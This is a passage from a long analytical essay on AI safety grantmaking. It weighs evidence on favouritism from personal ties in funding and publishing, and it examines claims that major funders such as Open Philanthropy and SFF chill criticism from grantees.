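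The committee in the model can discount the reviewer's advice because it knows which applications the reviewer has a stake in. A networked funder can do the same only if grantmakers disclose their ties and somebody else makes the decision. Without that disclosure, an approver who relies on the grantmaker's memo has to guess how much to discount it.

Li's evidence is less relevant to friendship than it may seem, because a reviewer who has cited an applicant knows the applicant's work but may never have met them. Her result is a good argument for letting specialists choose grants, but a much weaker one for letting them fund their friends. Knowing a subject also doesn't always make reviewers generous. In a grant experiment on "intellectual distance", Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Li had suggested that this could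 happen, since a reviewer may see an applicant in the same area as a competitor.

Li also thinks her estimate leaves out a cost. She told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect the NIH to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research or applications. A study of applications can't detect this damage, because it happens before a committee sees them. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li explained why the bias is hard to remove. A funder would like to tell its experts that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest", but the two have the same source.

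### Colleagues on the committee and at the journal

The best-known evidence of favouritism comes from Sweden. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) analysed all 114 applicants for the Swedish Medical Research Council's 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. The council refused to show Wennerås and Wold its reviewers' scores, but they appealed under Sweden's freedom-of-information rules, and in 1995 an administrative court ruled that the scores were public documents.

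Five reviewers scored each applicant's competence from 0 to 4, and scored the proposal's relevance and methods separately. Wennerås and Wold compared the competence scores with six measures of the applicants' publications. Applicants with a declared tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex with an equally good record. To make up that gap, an applicant without a tie needed 67 more "impact points", which add up the impact factors of the journals where an applicant has published. The average applicant had 40. The article is famous for finding that men had an almost equally large advantage over women.

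The estimate is imprecise because only about 14 applicants, or one in eight, had a tie. The confidence interval for the bonus runs from 29 to 105 impact points, and even the low end is worth more than a paper in *Nature*.

The council barred reviewers from scoring applicants they had ties to, so the extra points came from other committee members. SFF has a similar rule. Recusal may therefore limit the influence of personal ties less than it seems to, if the remaining reviewers know whose friend they are discussing.

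It's less clear that the points were undeserved. Wennerås and Wold compared scores with what applicants had already published and did not follow what they did afterwards. A committee may have known that a colleague's former student was abler than a short list of papers suggested. Wennerås and Wold replied to a similar objection that well-connected applicants did have stronger records on average, but had already received credit for them. That is a fair point, but a publication record is a poor guide to people who finished a doctorate within the past five years, and private knowledge could be most useful in judging them. The study found a large advantage for people with ties, some or all of which was probably favouritism.

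Sandström and Hällsten re-examined Swedish medical funding in 2008, using the same kind of declared ties. According to Sandström (2011), they too found that applicants with ties to a committee member had an advantage. Sandström attributed the scarcity of such studies to a lack of data. Few funders have published the kind of records that the Swedish court made the council release, and private foundations are not required to.

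Journals are easier to study because anyone can see what they publish and how often it is cited. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner once remarked that most of his economics papers had been "published by close friends". Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2012), in *Networks and Productivity*, a draft of an article they published two years later, asked whether editors lower their standards for friends. They collected more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals, going back to 1955. When a member of a university department became a journal's editor, the department published about twice as much in that journal during the editor's tenure. The increase began around the time of the appointment and mostly vanished the year after the editor left, so it is hard to attribute to a general improvement in the department's research.

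Brogaard and co-authors then found that articles by an editor's colleagues received roughly 10 to 20 per cent more citations than other articles in the same journal and year, after allowing for the usual standard of the university. Excluding self-citations and citations from the same journal made almost no difference. They concluded that editors used what they knew about colleagues to spot good papers that another editor would have thought too risky. For years economists cited this as evidence that connections help editors choose well.

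Brogaard and colleagues had not considered that editors also write papers. Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, took this into account by splitting each department's articles in 106 economics journals from 1990 to 2011 into those that a member of the editorial board had written or co-written and those that none had. A department published about 0.53 articles a year in a journal when none of its members sat on the board, and about 0.69 when one did. Articles that board members had written or co-written made up 73 per cent of the increase. In a set of 28 journals nearly identical to the 30 that Brogaard and colleagues studied, these articles made up essentially all of it.

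In the larger sample, colleagues did publish about a tenth more articles that no board member had worked on, and about a fifth more when the board member was an editor with the final say. Citations to these articles did not change significantly, so there was no sign that editors had found good work that others had overlooked or had accepted weaker work from friends. Citations fell by about 23 per cent for articles that board members wrote alone and published in their own journals while on the board.

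The evidence that personal ties improve choices by providing information is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2014. The clearest sign of favouritism is that people favour themselves, which rules against funding one's own organisation address directly. For ties between separate people, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher found in *Clubs and Networks in Economics* that shared professional backgrounds strongly influenced the decisions of both editors and reviewers at one economics journal, the *Journal of Human Resources*. This influence could come from either information or favouritism.

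### Friendship among the people who decide

The effects of personal ties are easier to study in venture capital than in science, because strangers decide whether an investment has succeeded. *The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) counted an investment as successful if the company later sold shares to the public. The researchers collected biographies of 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003, and looked at pairs who had backed the same company.

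Investors tended to choose partners like themselves. Two who had gone to the same university were 20.5 per cent more likely to invest together, and two from the same ethnic minority were 22.8 per cent more likely. But these ties lowered the chance of success, by 18 per cent if the two had once worked for the same employer, by 22 per cent if they had attended the same undergraduate college, and by 25 per cent if they came from the same ethnic minority. Similar ability had the opposite effect. One investor with a degree from a top university raised the chance of success by 9 per cent, and a second raised it by a further 11 per cent.

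Gompers and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an investor they call Mr A, who made 14 joint investments. Four of the companies went public, all from the nine deals in which he and his partners shared only a top degree. None of the five deals he made with people from his own ethnic background succeeded. Four successes spread at random over the 14 deals would miss all of those five about one time in eight, so the evidence for the pattern comes from the thousands of other investors.

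The losses are about as large as in the earlier example of a funder who overrated friends. But the study measured ties between investors, not ties between investors and the founders they backed. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a group of recommenders or funders with the same background supporting a project together, rather than a grantmaker who knows a grantee well.

Gompers and colleagues found that investors with a lot in common picked slightly less promising companies, but that this explained little of the gap in performance. Most of it seemed to come from poor decisions after the investment, when the investors usually sat on the company's board. Gompers and colleagues suggest that similar people may want to agree with one another and give too little weight to outside advice. In research funding, this matters most for active grantmakers, because they help to shape the project. The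 published version, *The cost of friendship* (2016), reports that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments, which are the closest business equivalent to a young research field.

Du and Hellmann, in *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, studied relationships between whole firms among the 50 leading American venture capital firms. Firms with deeper relationships had worse results when they sold their investments, and afterwards they invested together less. So investors do seem to learn, slowly, that a comfortable partnership has become a bad one. They can learn this because they eventually find out what each company was worth.

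### One person's judgement against a panel's scores

A funder worried that friendship distorts choices could instead fund the proposals with the highest average score from a panel, but *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that averaging works against novel ideas, which seldom get consistently high ratings. A proposal that two reviewers give 5 out of 5 and a third gives 1 averages 3.7, and ranks below one that all three give 4.

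*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 real projects, then could revise their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favourable one. Whether the other evaluators worked in a similar area made no measurable difference. Funders who phone one another about applicants may also be swayed more by doubts than by enthusiasm, so one funder's doubts could stop a project from being funded.

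Review scores also don't separate good applicants very finely. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found that better NIH panel scores were associated with more publications and citations. But Arturo Casadevall and colleagues, whose work was described in Lab Manager, found that projects ranked around the 20th percentile were about as likely as the top-ranked ones to become the most cited. Panels could tell very good science from poor science, but could not make much finer distinctions. Some scientists have therefore proposed that funders reject the clearly deficient applications and choose among the rest by lottery.

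A lottery would remove favouritism, but it would also discard any information the grantmakers had. To measure how much they knew, the funder could ask them to record their favourites before the draw, then check some years later whether the favourites who won had done better than the other winners. Since chance would have decided who got the money, the funder wouldn't have to worry that favourites had done better because of larger or earlier grants.

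The US energy research agency ARPA-E allows a comparison between panels and individuals, because one programme director can overrule the scores of outside reviewers. The directors are technical experts hired for three-year terms. Each director sets a technical goal, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals. After outside reviewers score the proposals, the director recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees.

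Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which programme directors selected 31 per cent. Of the funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent would not have been chosen if each programme had selected proposals by average score alone. The figure would have been about 69 per cent if directors had ignored the scores, so they gave the scores some weight. Directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, particularly those with at least one strong supporter, and a very low score from another reviewer did not deter them. Among proposals with the same average score, they also favoured those that a reviewer had called "creative".

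In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation*, one former director says the directors deliberately kept only proposals with at least one extremely enthusiastic reader. Each director then made the hard choices in their own area. A single keen recommender had much the same power at SFF in 2021.

Goldstein and Kearney then compared the publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest from 165 finished projects. The projects that directors had chosen despite low scores did about as well as the others. Only two of 15 comparisons showed differences that stood out, both for projects that one reviewer had scored very low. Those projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, and somewhat less likely to produce any of the three results.

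This is encouraging for individual judgement, but it doesn't prove that the directors had good judgement. We would expect equal results if directors could recognise good projects that reviewers had missed, but also if neither the scores nor the directors could predict much and the directors had in effect picked at random from the low scorers. To tell these explanations apart, Goldstein and Kearney would have needed to know what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, which they could not observe. The sample is also small. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The projects were also at most about six years old, while the agency aims to produce rare breakthroughs over decades.

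ARPA-E also limits its directors in ways that most networked funders do not. It publishes its calls, so directors choose from proposals that anyone could submit. They see several outside reviews, including hostile ones, and another director takes over when one has a conflict of interest. Their short terms, in the former director's words, leave "no time for building empires". Staff told Goldstein and Kearney that directors still used personal knowledge, sometimes giving a review more or less weight according to what they knew of the reviewer. The example supports letting one well-informed person decide, but not letting that person draw the candidates from their friends.

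How a funder treats a project after choosing it may matter as much as the choice. Goldstein and Kearney's earlier article, *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020), describes how ARPA-E staff can abandon a project, shrink it or expand its budget and timetable as results come in. Other funders leave scientists alone. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for long periods and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. This supports Karnofsky's advice to back strong people with few conditions. But the study is about the freedom scientists had once they were chosen, and it does not suggest that a funder needs to know them socially to choose them.

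### What carries over to AI safety

These studies support relying on people who know a subject much more strongly than they support relying on people who know the applicant. Danielle Li measured knowledge of someone's work and found a small net benefit. The Swedish council's ties were professional or personal, and probably brought some undeserved points. Gompers and colleagues measured shared background and found harm. In AI safety, knowledge of the subject and personal ties usually come together, since a grantmaker who understands a line of research has often worked, trained or lived with the people who do it. That makes it hard for a funder to use the knowledge without the personal ties, which is the problem Li described at the NIH.

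A bigger difficulty is how the studies measure success. The results most favourable to ties come from studies that count citations, which other researchers in the field supply. The least favourable come from venture capital, where success depends on people who buy shares and have no reason to care who went to college together. The contrast may be a coincidence, because the studies differ in other ways. Still, a funder should worry about it, because researchers in an insular field can cite one another.

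Suppose ten teams work on each of two equally good ideas. A funder prefers one and pays 80 newcomers to join it, while 20 newcomers take up the other. Each newcomer writes one paper, which cites five of the ten original teams working on the same idea. The original teams then average 40 citations each on the favoured idea and 10 on the other. The funder could point to these citations as proof that it had chosen well, though its own money had produced them.

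This could happen in biomedicine too, but it would be hard for a single committee to do there, because the NIH has about 180 standing committees, and drug companies, charities and other countries also decide which ideas grow. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is large enough to do it alone. Brogaard and colleagues excluded citations from an editor's own journal. A fair test in AI safety would likewise exclude citations from people paid by the same funder, and would look instead at whether outside researchers repeated a result or an AI company adopted a method. Many AI safety grants also fund policy work, courses and new organisations, which citations hardly measure.

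A mistaken judgement also does more harm when there are fewer funders. In the years that Li studied, an NIH applicant whom one committee disliked could revise the application and resubmit it up to twice, and the committee's dozens of members diluted any one person's bias. An unfavourable opinion is harder to escape in AI safety, where funders share references. The bias that Li measured in one reviewer among many would have a larger effect if that reviewer made the decision alone. None of these studies measured how far the fear of an unfavourable opinion keeps people from criticising their funders.

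In a young field, personal ties may be more informative but also more open to bias. Li's applicants had years of publications, so she could use citations to show that reviewers recognised good work. Newcomers to AI safety often have no publications, so a referee's private information may be more useful than it was at the NIH. But there is also more room for favouritism, because nobody can check the referee's opinion against a record, and venture capitalists with shared backgrounds did worst when the companies they backed were youngest. As AI safety researchers publish more, a funder can use Li's method on its own files. Many rejected applicants post their research online anyway, so the funder could compare the work of strangers it rejected with that of friends it funded.

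## What disagreement costs a grantee

Critics of networked funding often say it stifles dissent, which can mean three different things. A funder might punish people who criticise it, it might decline to fund work it disagrees with, or grantees might keep quiet because they expect to lose money, whether or not they would. Any of these would reduce open argument in a field, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

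Punishment means that a grantee loses money because of something they said, although their work is as good as before. It sometimes leaves a clear record. The advocacy group 18 Million Rising lost a quarter of its budget over one post about the war in Gaza, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit*. Where no single case is so clear, a pattern across grants could be evidence. Suppose a funder usually renews 80 per cent of its grants, but renews only five of the ten held by people who criticised it in public. Chance alone would produce a result that bad about one time in 30.

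Funders ordinarily turn down research they think is useless, whether the applicant is polite or rude. To tell this from punishment, an outsider would need to know whether the same plan would have been refused from someone who had never criticized the funder. A funder that turns down too much work can still narrow a field, but if it isn't punishing criticism, the people it rejects have no reason to hide their opinions from it.

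A chilling effect can exist even if the funder has never cut off a critic, because grantees keep quiet when they expect a penalty, rightly or wrongly. The evidence would have to come from the grantees: drafts they abandoned, answers they gave anonymously, or opinions they began to publish once they no longer needed the money.

### Cremer and Kemp

The best-known case in this field began in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study threats to humanity's survival. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the field. It combined the study of extinction with a moral view that gives enormous weight to a vast, technologically advanced future population.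 They objected that few people hold this view, that its central definitions were ambiguous, and that it could justify dangerous measures in the name of preventing extinction. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which future would be best, to borrow methods from established risk assessment, and to give the public more say in the policies they recommend.

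In an accompanying post on an effective altruism (EA) web forum, Cremer and Kemp wrote that senior scholars had told them privately that anyone who criticised central figures in EA would be unable to get money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. They said some of the same scholars had then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." They thought the fear did harm either way, and that no field working under it could be free or fair.

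So they alleged a chilling effect but explicitly not punishment. They also kept the scholars' names private, which was considerate but means nobody else can ask the scholars what they saw.

In one detailed reply, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy found it inconceivable that the funder would cut off the Future of Humanity Institute, with its dozens of researchers, over a single paper. The commenter pointed to the steady flow of grants the institute had received. The Cambridge centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no such grant to lose.

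The argument from the institute's grants is weaker than it sounds. The commenter wrote soon after the paper came out, so the grants came before the paper. They show that Open Philanthropy paid an institute that employed a future critic, but not how it treated the institute afterwards. A little evidence about that comes from Oliver Habryka, later one of Open Philanthropy's fiercest critics. He recalled in 2024 that it had funded, directly or indirectly, almost everyone on a long list of people and organisations in 2022, and the list included the institute. Oxford closed the institute in 2024, so there is no later evidence.

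The same commenter's better argument was that evidence of punishment should have turned up by then. In three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the commenter had heard many private conversations between leaders and large funders, and had looked for proof of retaliation and found none. Accusations stayed vague even when the accuser had left the community and had less to lose. The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, had reportedly spent months collecting reports of censorship, but the relevant part of the resulting article contained only one actual incident, a moderator's deletion of a Facebook post in 2013. The commenter admitted being more trusting than most people and having seen important people respond badly to good criticism.

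One of the paper's two authors largely agreed. They had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found the answers unconvincing, and this author's own experience with people at Open Philanthropy "in fact suggests the opposite". The author was worried about the people between Open Philanthropy and junior researchers. Some who had influence over junior researchers' money and jobs believed that Open Philanthropy would retaliate and acted on that belief, which could do harm even if Open Philanthropy itself behaved well.

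Another commenter suggested that warnings about funding can be a way of avoiding a more hurtful conversation. The commenter invented a story in which a manager at a charity evaluator thinks a new researcher's paper is poor and hostile to the organisation's purpose, but can't bring herself to say so, and says instead that it may endanger the organisation's income. The commenter had no evidence that anything like this had happened to Cremer or Kemp, and another participant called the story an attempt at character assassination. But the general point is sound. When a superior tells a junior researcher that funders will object, the warning may not reflect what the superior thinks or what the funders would do.

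The authors also said that every reviewer they approached had criticisms, which they accepted as normal. But the only ones who told them that the paper lacked rigour, or was not "loving enough", were effective altruists whom it had upset. Upsetting a colleague loses a researcher some goodwill in a field that uses a peer review panel, but in networked funding a grantmaker may also ring that colleague the next year to ask about the researcher.

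### Good Ventures draws back

The next big quarrel concerned Open Philanthropy's main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave several sub-causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones soon. It had told the affected grantees, and Open Philanthropy apologised for the surprise. Neither published a full list of the sub-causes at the time. One reader of the announcement said they included wild animal welfare, work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether AI systems might have minds that matter morally.

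Moskovitz's own comments slightly complicate the impression that this was a donor declining work. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) explains that the forum lists these comments as anonymous because he has since deleted his account, but their content leaves little doubt that he wrote them. He said that every grant used up attention and energy as well as money, and that he had less attention and energy for causes that did not convince him. He had spoken of reducing his "attack surface", by which he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about which causes he should support. Criticism can therefore cost grantees money even if the donor feels no spite. If each grant in a controversial area brings the donor another argument, he may leave the area, and the grantees there lose their funding whether or not they joined in.

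Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued with Moskovitz at length. Lightcone hosts the discussion site LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for all of Lightcone's other programmes. At one point Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's account of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This is the clearest admission of a chilling effect by any funder in the field, although it concerned the funder's advisers, not its grantees.

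Habryka made a wider accusation on LessWrong the same year. He described it as speculation about behaviour that people take care to make deniable, though he was confident about the broad trend. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", which he attributed to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. He said it now wanted to fund almost none of the organisations he had been excited about. To get its money, he said, people had to avoid saying strange or controversial things or falling out with its allies. He expected that nobody would state this as a condition, but that people who failed to take the hint would get less and less money.

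This accusation combines all three charges. According to a footnote, by "unable to get funding" Habryka meant unable to get it for the work that people themselves considered most important, which is a complaint about declined work. In his remark about controversial opinions he alleges a penalty for speech, and in his remark about taking the hint he describes how grantees might learn to censor themselves. His list of the excluded is the easiest part for others to check, and he corrected it himself, pointing to two organisations that Open Philanthropy had recently funded and a few people who could probably get money if they asked. He also thought that Open Philanthropy had become fairly relaxed about grantees who criticised OpenAI, and that criticising Anthropic carried only a slight risk.

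Another commenter, who disagreed with Habryka on many points, had a similar impression of the culture around Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought people there put great weight on checking with one another before speaking or acting, and criticised action much more readily than inaction. The commenter suspected that some of the most influential public warnings about AI would never have appeared if the people behind them had been closer to the funder. Neither commenter gave an example of a grantee who had lost funding after criticising it.

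Luke Muehlhauser replied for Open Philanthropy in late 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in a major way about the basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He wrote that its grantees often argued with one another and sometimes pushed for nearly opposite policies, and that most of the guesses he had seen about why it had refused someone were wrong. He agreed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. But he said the boundary was fuzzy and far from where Habryka had put it, and that other donors advised by his team had money available for such work.

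Muehlhauser's figure is good evidence that a grantee need not share the funder's beliefs. It would be better evidence if he had said how many people the organisation had funded in total, or how often sceptics who applied got grants. The figure also concerns disagreement with the funder's beliefs about AI, rather than criticism of the funder. A professor who thinks fears about AI are overblown, and takes a grant to study how to make models more reliable, is doing work the funder wants and has no need to criticise the funder. Muehlhauser's colleague later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, not the funder.

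Habryka accepted the main point, that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. His best guess was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that publicly criticising Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommended grant went through. The two men's remaining disagreement was mainly about the donor, and neither had offered a case that could settle it.

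Later events don't fit the punishment explanation very well. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to consider research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. In 2026 Habryka opened his own funding platform. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) lists about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round, with the prospect of $10 million over the year. It also lists $10 million from Jaan Tallinn if others match it, even though Habryka had also attacked the fund that distributes much of Tallinn's money.

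Most of this money passes through the platform to other people. At the standard fee of 3 per cent, Moskovitz's first contribution would bring the organisation running the platform at most $150,000. Still, a donor who wanted to punish a critic would be unlikely to let him help decide where millions of dollars went.

Zvi Mowshowitz's case at SFF is similar. After he published an unflattering account of the 2021 round, SFF had him back as a recommender, and by 2026 he had served four times. But both men have large readerships and a reputation for bluntness, and a funder who dropped either of them would face public criticism. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what a doctoral student in a second year of funding should expect.

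### SFF and the advocacy groups

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) clashed with advocacy groups in 2026 over rules rather than out of personal displeasure. Its speculation grants are advances that get applicants into a grant round and support them while they wait for the result. Most recipients get this money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. A group that applied by the 22 April deadline and received no advance might have to wait until the end of the year for money.

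In the conversation that Chen published, Habryka said SFF had suddenly blocked these advances to every advocacy organisation. About 25 groups had been told to expect money through the usual process, he said, and then learned that SFF did not want to pay them that way. He guessed the decision had delayed $5 million to $6 million, with a range of $3 million to $10 million. His central guess comes to around $220,000 per group, and the total is about a sixth of everything SFF recommended in 2025. Habryka said this decision finally pushed him to build his own platform.

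*SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of that year's recommenders, partly confirms his account. It says that confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to avoid funding a large share of advocacy projects, wasted evaluators' time and left applicants uncertain. The head of the company that runs SFF replied, correcting several details about software and workload and pointing out that SFF's chosen grantors had approved more than $8 million in advances in April and May. He did not mention the advocacy rules. The two figures can both be right, since the $8 million may have gone to other groups or may include approvals that SFF later held up.

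Nothing in these accounts suggests that the 25 groups had criticised SFF, so the freeze looks like a decision to decline or postpone a type of work. It hurt more than most refusals because advocacy groups had few other funders. A comment on *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* names SFF as one of only a couple of large funders willing to support campaigning about catastrophic risks from AI. A group that had hired people in expectation of the advance would also be more careful with the next funder.

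Another rule that Habryka described had a plainer effect on speech. Anyone who did something that remotely looked like advocating violence, or told a joke in which a fictional character advocated it, would lose access to SFF's money for ever. The rule itself may be narrower than his summary, which comes from an AI-edited transcript. A fund whose grantees warn that AI could kill everyone has good reason to avoid anyone who wants to use force. The problem is that the rule combines a vague offence with a lifetime ban. Suppose a group expects $300,000 a year from SFF for ten years, and its director sees a 2 per cent chance that someone will misread a piece of satire and the group will be banned. Publishing it then carries an expected cost of $60,000. A sensible director would cut the satire, and probably some serious writing about political violence.

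One reader of the post about SFF, who had been a recommender in the same round, agreed with all of its criticisms but was holding back the one that mattered most to them, because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September. The request may have been quite reasonable, since people don't like having a draft policy attacked in public. It is also a rare recorded example of a funder asking someone to withhold criticism, and the person agreeing, while the criticism could still have changed the policy. We know about it only because the person mentioned it in passing.

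### Why silence is hard to measure

Unwritten criticism leaves no record. In 2023 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed how few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy the site contained and invited readers to add theirs. Of the eight comments that followed, several corrected the post or offered innocent explanations for what it described, and only a few raised new complaints. This could mean that people had little to complain about or that they were afraid to complain.

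The people who speak up differ from those who stay quiet. Some are secure, like a well-known writer with subscribers or a professor with tenure. Others have already been turned down, like the head of the Center for AI Policy, whose count of grantmakers came after three rejections. Secure critics can make speaking up look safer than it is. Suppose 100 grantees privately think their funder is making a serious mistake. Twenty are secure and say so, and the funder drops one of them. The other 80 say nothing, but the funder would have dropped 32 of them if they had spoken. An observer would see one critic in 20 dropped, when the risk across all 100 was about one in three. Rejected applicants can make the risk look too high, because they may blame their opinions for a decision made for other reasons.

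Funders make this worse by keeping their reasons private. Linch gave good reasons for not publishing harsh judgements of applicants, but an applicant who hears only "no" has to guess why. Muehlhauser may be right that most of these guesses are wrong, but the applicants' friends still hear them.

No one seems to have published a survey, with a defined sample and a response rate, that asks AI safety grantees whether they have held back criticism of a funder. Such a survey would be cheap to run but hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher writes to 300 grantees, 120 answer, and 36 say they have kept quiet for fear of losing money. That is 30 per cent of the answers. If the 180 who did not reply had nothing to report, the true figure is 12 per cent, and if they were all too frightened to reply, it is 72 per cent. The organisation best placed to run the survey would probably itself be a Coefficient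 Giving grantee.

Social scientists can estimate how common a sensitive behaviour is without asking anyone to admit to it. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have withheld criticism of a funder because I feared losing money". The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people the extra statement describes, and nobody can tell who they are. However, the method needs a lot of people. If 300 grantees took part and their answers typically varied by about one statement, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the survey could find no self-censorship even if a fifth of grantees were censoring themselves.

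Comparing what grantees say before and after they become less dependent on a funder may be more informative. If fear keeps them quiet, they should become more critical after their last grant ends, or after a second large donor offers them money. Anyone could count these criticisms, because the posts and grants are mostly public. The argument that people who left the community had no evidence of retaliation is an informal version of this test, and it is evidence against widespread punishment. It is weaker evidence against self-censorship, because people who leave AI safety jobs usually keep friends in the field and may want to return.

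### When one funder supplies most of the money

A large enough funder can deter criticism even if it never retaliates. Suppose two researchers each think there is a 5 per cent chance that a funder will drop them for criticising it. One has ten funders who each pay a tenth of her budget, so her expected loss from criticising one of them is 0.5 per cent of her budget. The other gets 70 per cent of her budget from a single funder, roughly Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding in 2025, so her expected loss is 3.5 per cent. If that funder publicly promised to treat critics fairly, she might come to think the risk was only 2 per cent, but she would still lose 70 per cent of her budget if it dropped her. Her expected loss would then be 1.4 per cent, nearly three times that of the researcher with ten funders.

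People in charge of others have even more to lose. Imagine an institute with 40 staff that receives $4 million a year from one funder. A junior researcher paid $100,000 wants to publish a critique, and everyone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the institute will lose its grant as a result. The researcher's expected loss is $1,000 a year. The director's is $40,000 a year, and 39 other people's jobs are also at risk. The director may well advise against publication even if the researcher is willing to take the risk, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp said had happened to them. If the institute had five equal funders and risked losing only one, the director's expected loss would be $8,000 a year.

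Funding through personal networks can put researchers who criticise a funder at a disadvantage, even when nobody wants to punish them. Disputes with colleagues come up in reference calls, and a researcher who has publicly accused a funder of bad judgement has, in a sense, fallen out with colleagues. A referee can honestly mention this, and a grantmaker can honestly mark the applicant down for it. The applicant would not be able to tell this from a judgement that the proposal was weak. A panel that scored only the proposal would probably never hear about the dispute.

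When one funder is much larger than the others, its refusal is also closer to a veto. By Habryka's estimate, Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so the causes it left in 2024 received less than $30 million a year. That was a small change for the donor, but the LTFF, long the usual alternative for individuals, averaged about $4 million a year. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* called it very fair for Moskovitz not to fund things he did not want to defend, but asked Open Philanthropy to publish what its grantmakers would otherwise have supported, so that other donors could step in. A reader of Muehlhauser's reply made the same request, because someone planning a career in a niche needs to know that the largest funder will not pay for it.

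The staff of a large adviser depend on the donor too. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy's estimates of how much good a grant would do were least reliable on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, since staff who kept disagreeing with the donor would gradually lose the donor's confidence. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90 per cent. If Habryka was right about the pressure on staff, a grantmaker who was persuaded by a grantee's criticism of the donor's view would have little power to help.

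Open Philanthropy agreed in 2024 that relying so much on one donor was a structural risk, and Muehlhauser hoped that several funders of similar size would appear. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had earlier discouraged him from building alternatives, including SFF. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. He had felt that the field was getting a variety of funders when FTX arrived, and the problem worried him again after FTX collapsed.

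New donors face a version of the same difficulty. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that people who reveal that they have money to give away may lose the ability to have normal conversations, because everyone they meet has a reason to please them. He worried about this for himself as an evaluator and had not noticed it happening at SFF, but such a change would be hard to notice. More donors would still make criticism less risky, but only if a grantee who offended one could get a fair hearing from another, and that is less likely if the donors all rely on the same few advisers.

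## How AI safety funders have answered the charge

AI safety funders have been answering these complaints for about ten years. In the 2016 essay where Karnofsky refused to keep friends out of grantmaking, he also listed precautions Open Philanthropy would take. Funders have since tried publishing their reasons, appointing several judges, regranting and open calls. Most of these measures change only one stage of a grant. A conflict-of-interest rule, for example, can stop a grantmaker from favouring a friend, but it can't help a stranger whose proposal the grantmaker never sees.

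### Declaring ties

Karnofsky's list had five items. Staff would always tell decision-makers about any relevant connections. They would look hard for other viewpoints, including the best counterarguments. Key staff would try to understand the main issues themselves, without leaning on friends and advisers. Everyone would keep asking how their relationships might be distorting their judgement, and would consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant.

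Telling the decision-maker about a personal tie is probably the most useful of the five precautions, because it lets the approver discount the recommendation, as the committee does in Danielle Li's model. Asking oneself about bias is the weakest, since people who like a friend's idea usually believe they like it on its merits. Searching for counterarguments is aimed most directly at insularity, but it works only if staff think to ask people outside their circle.

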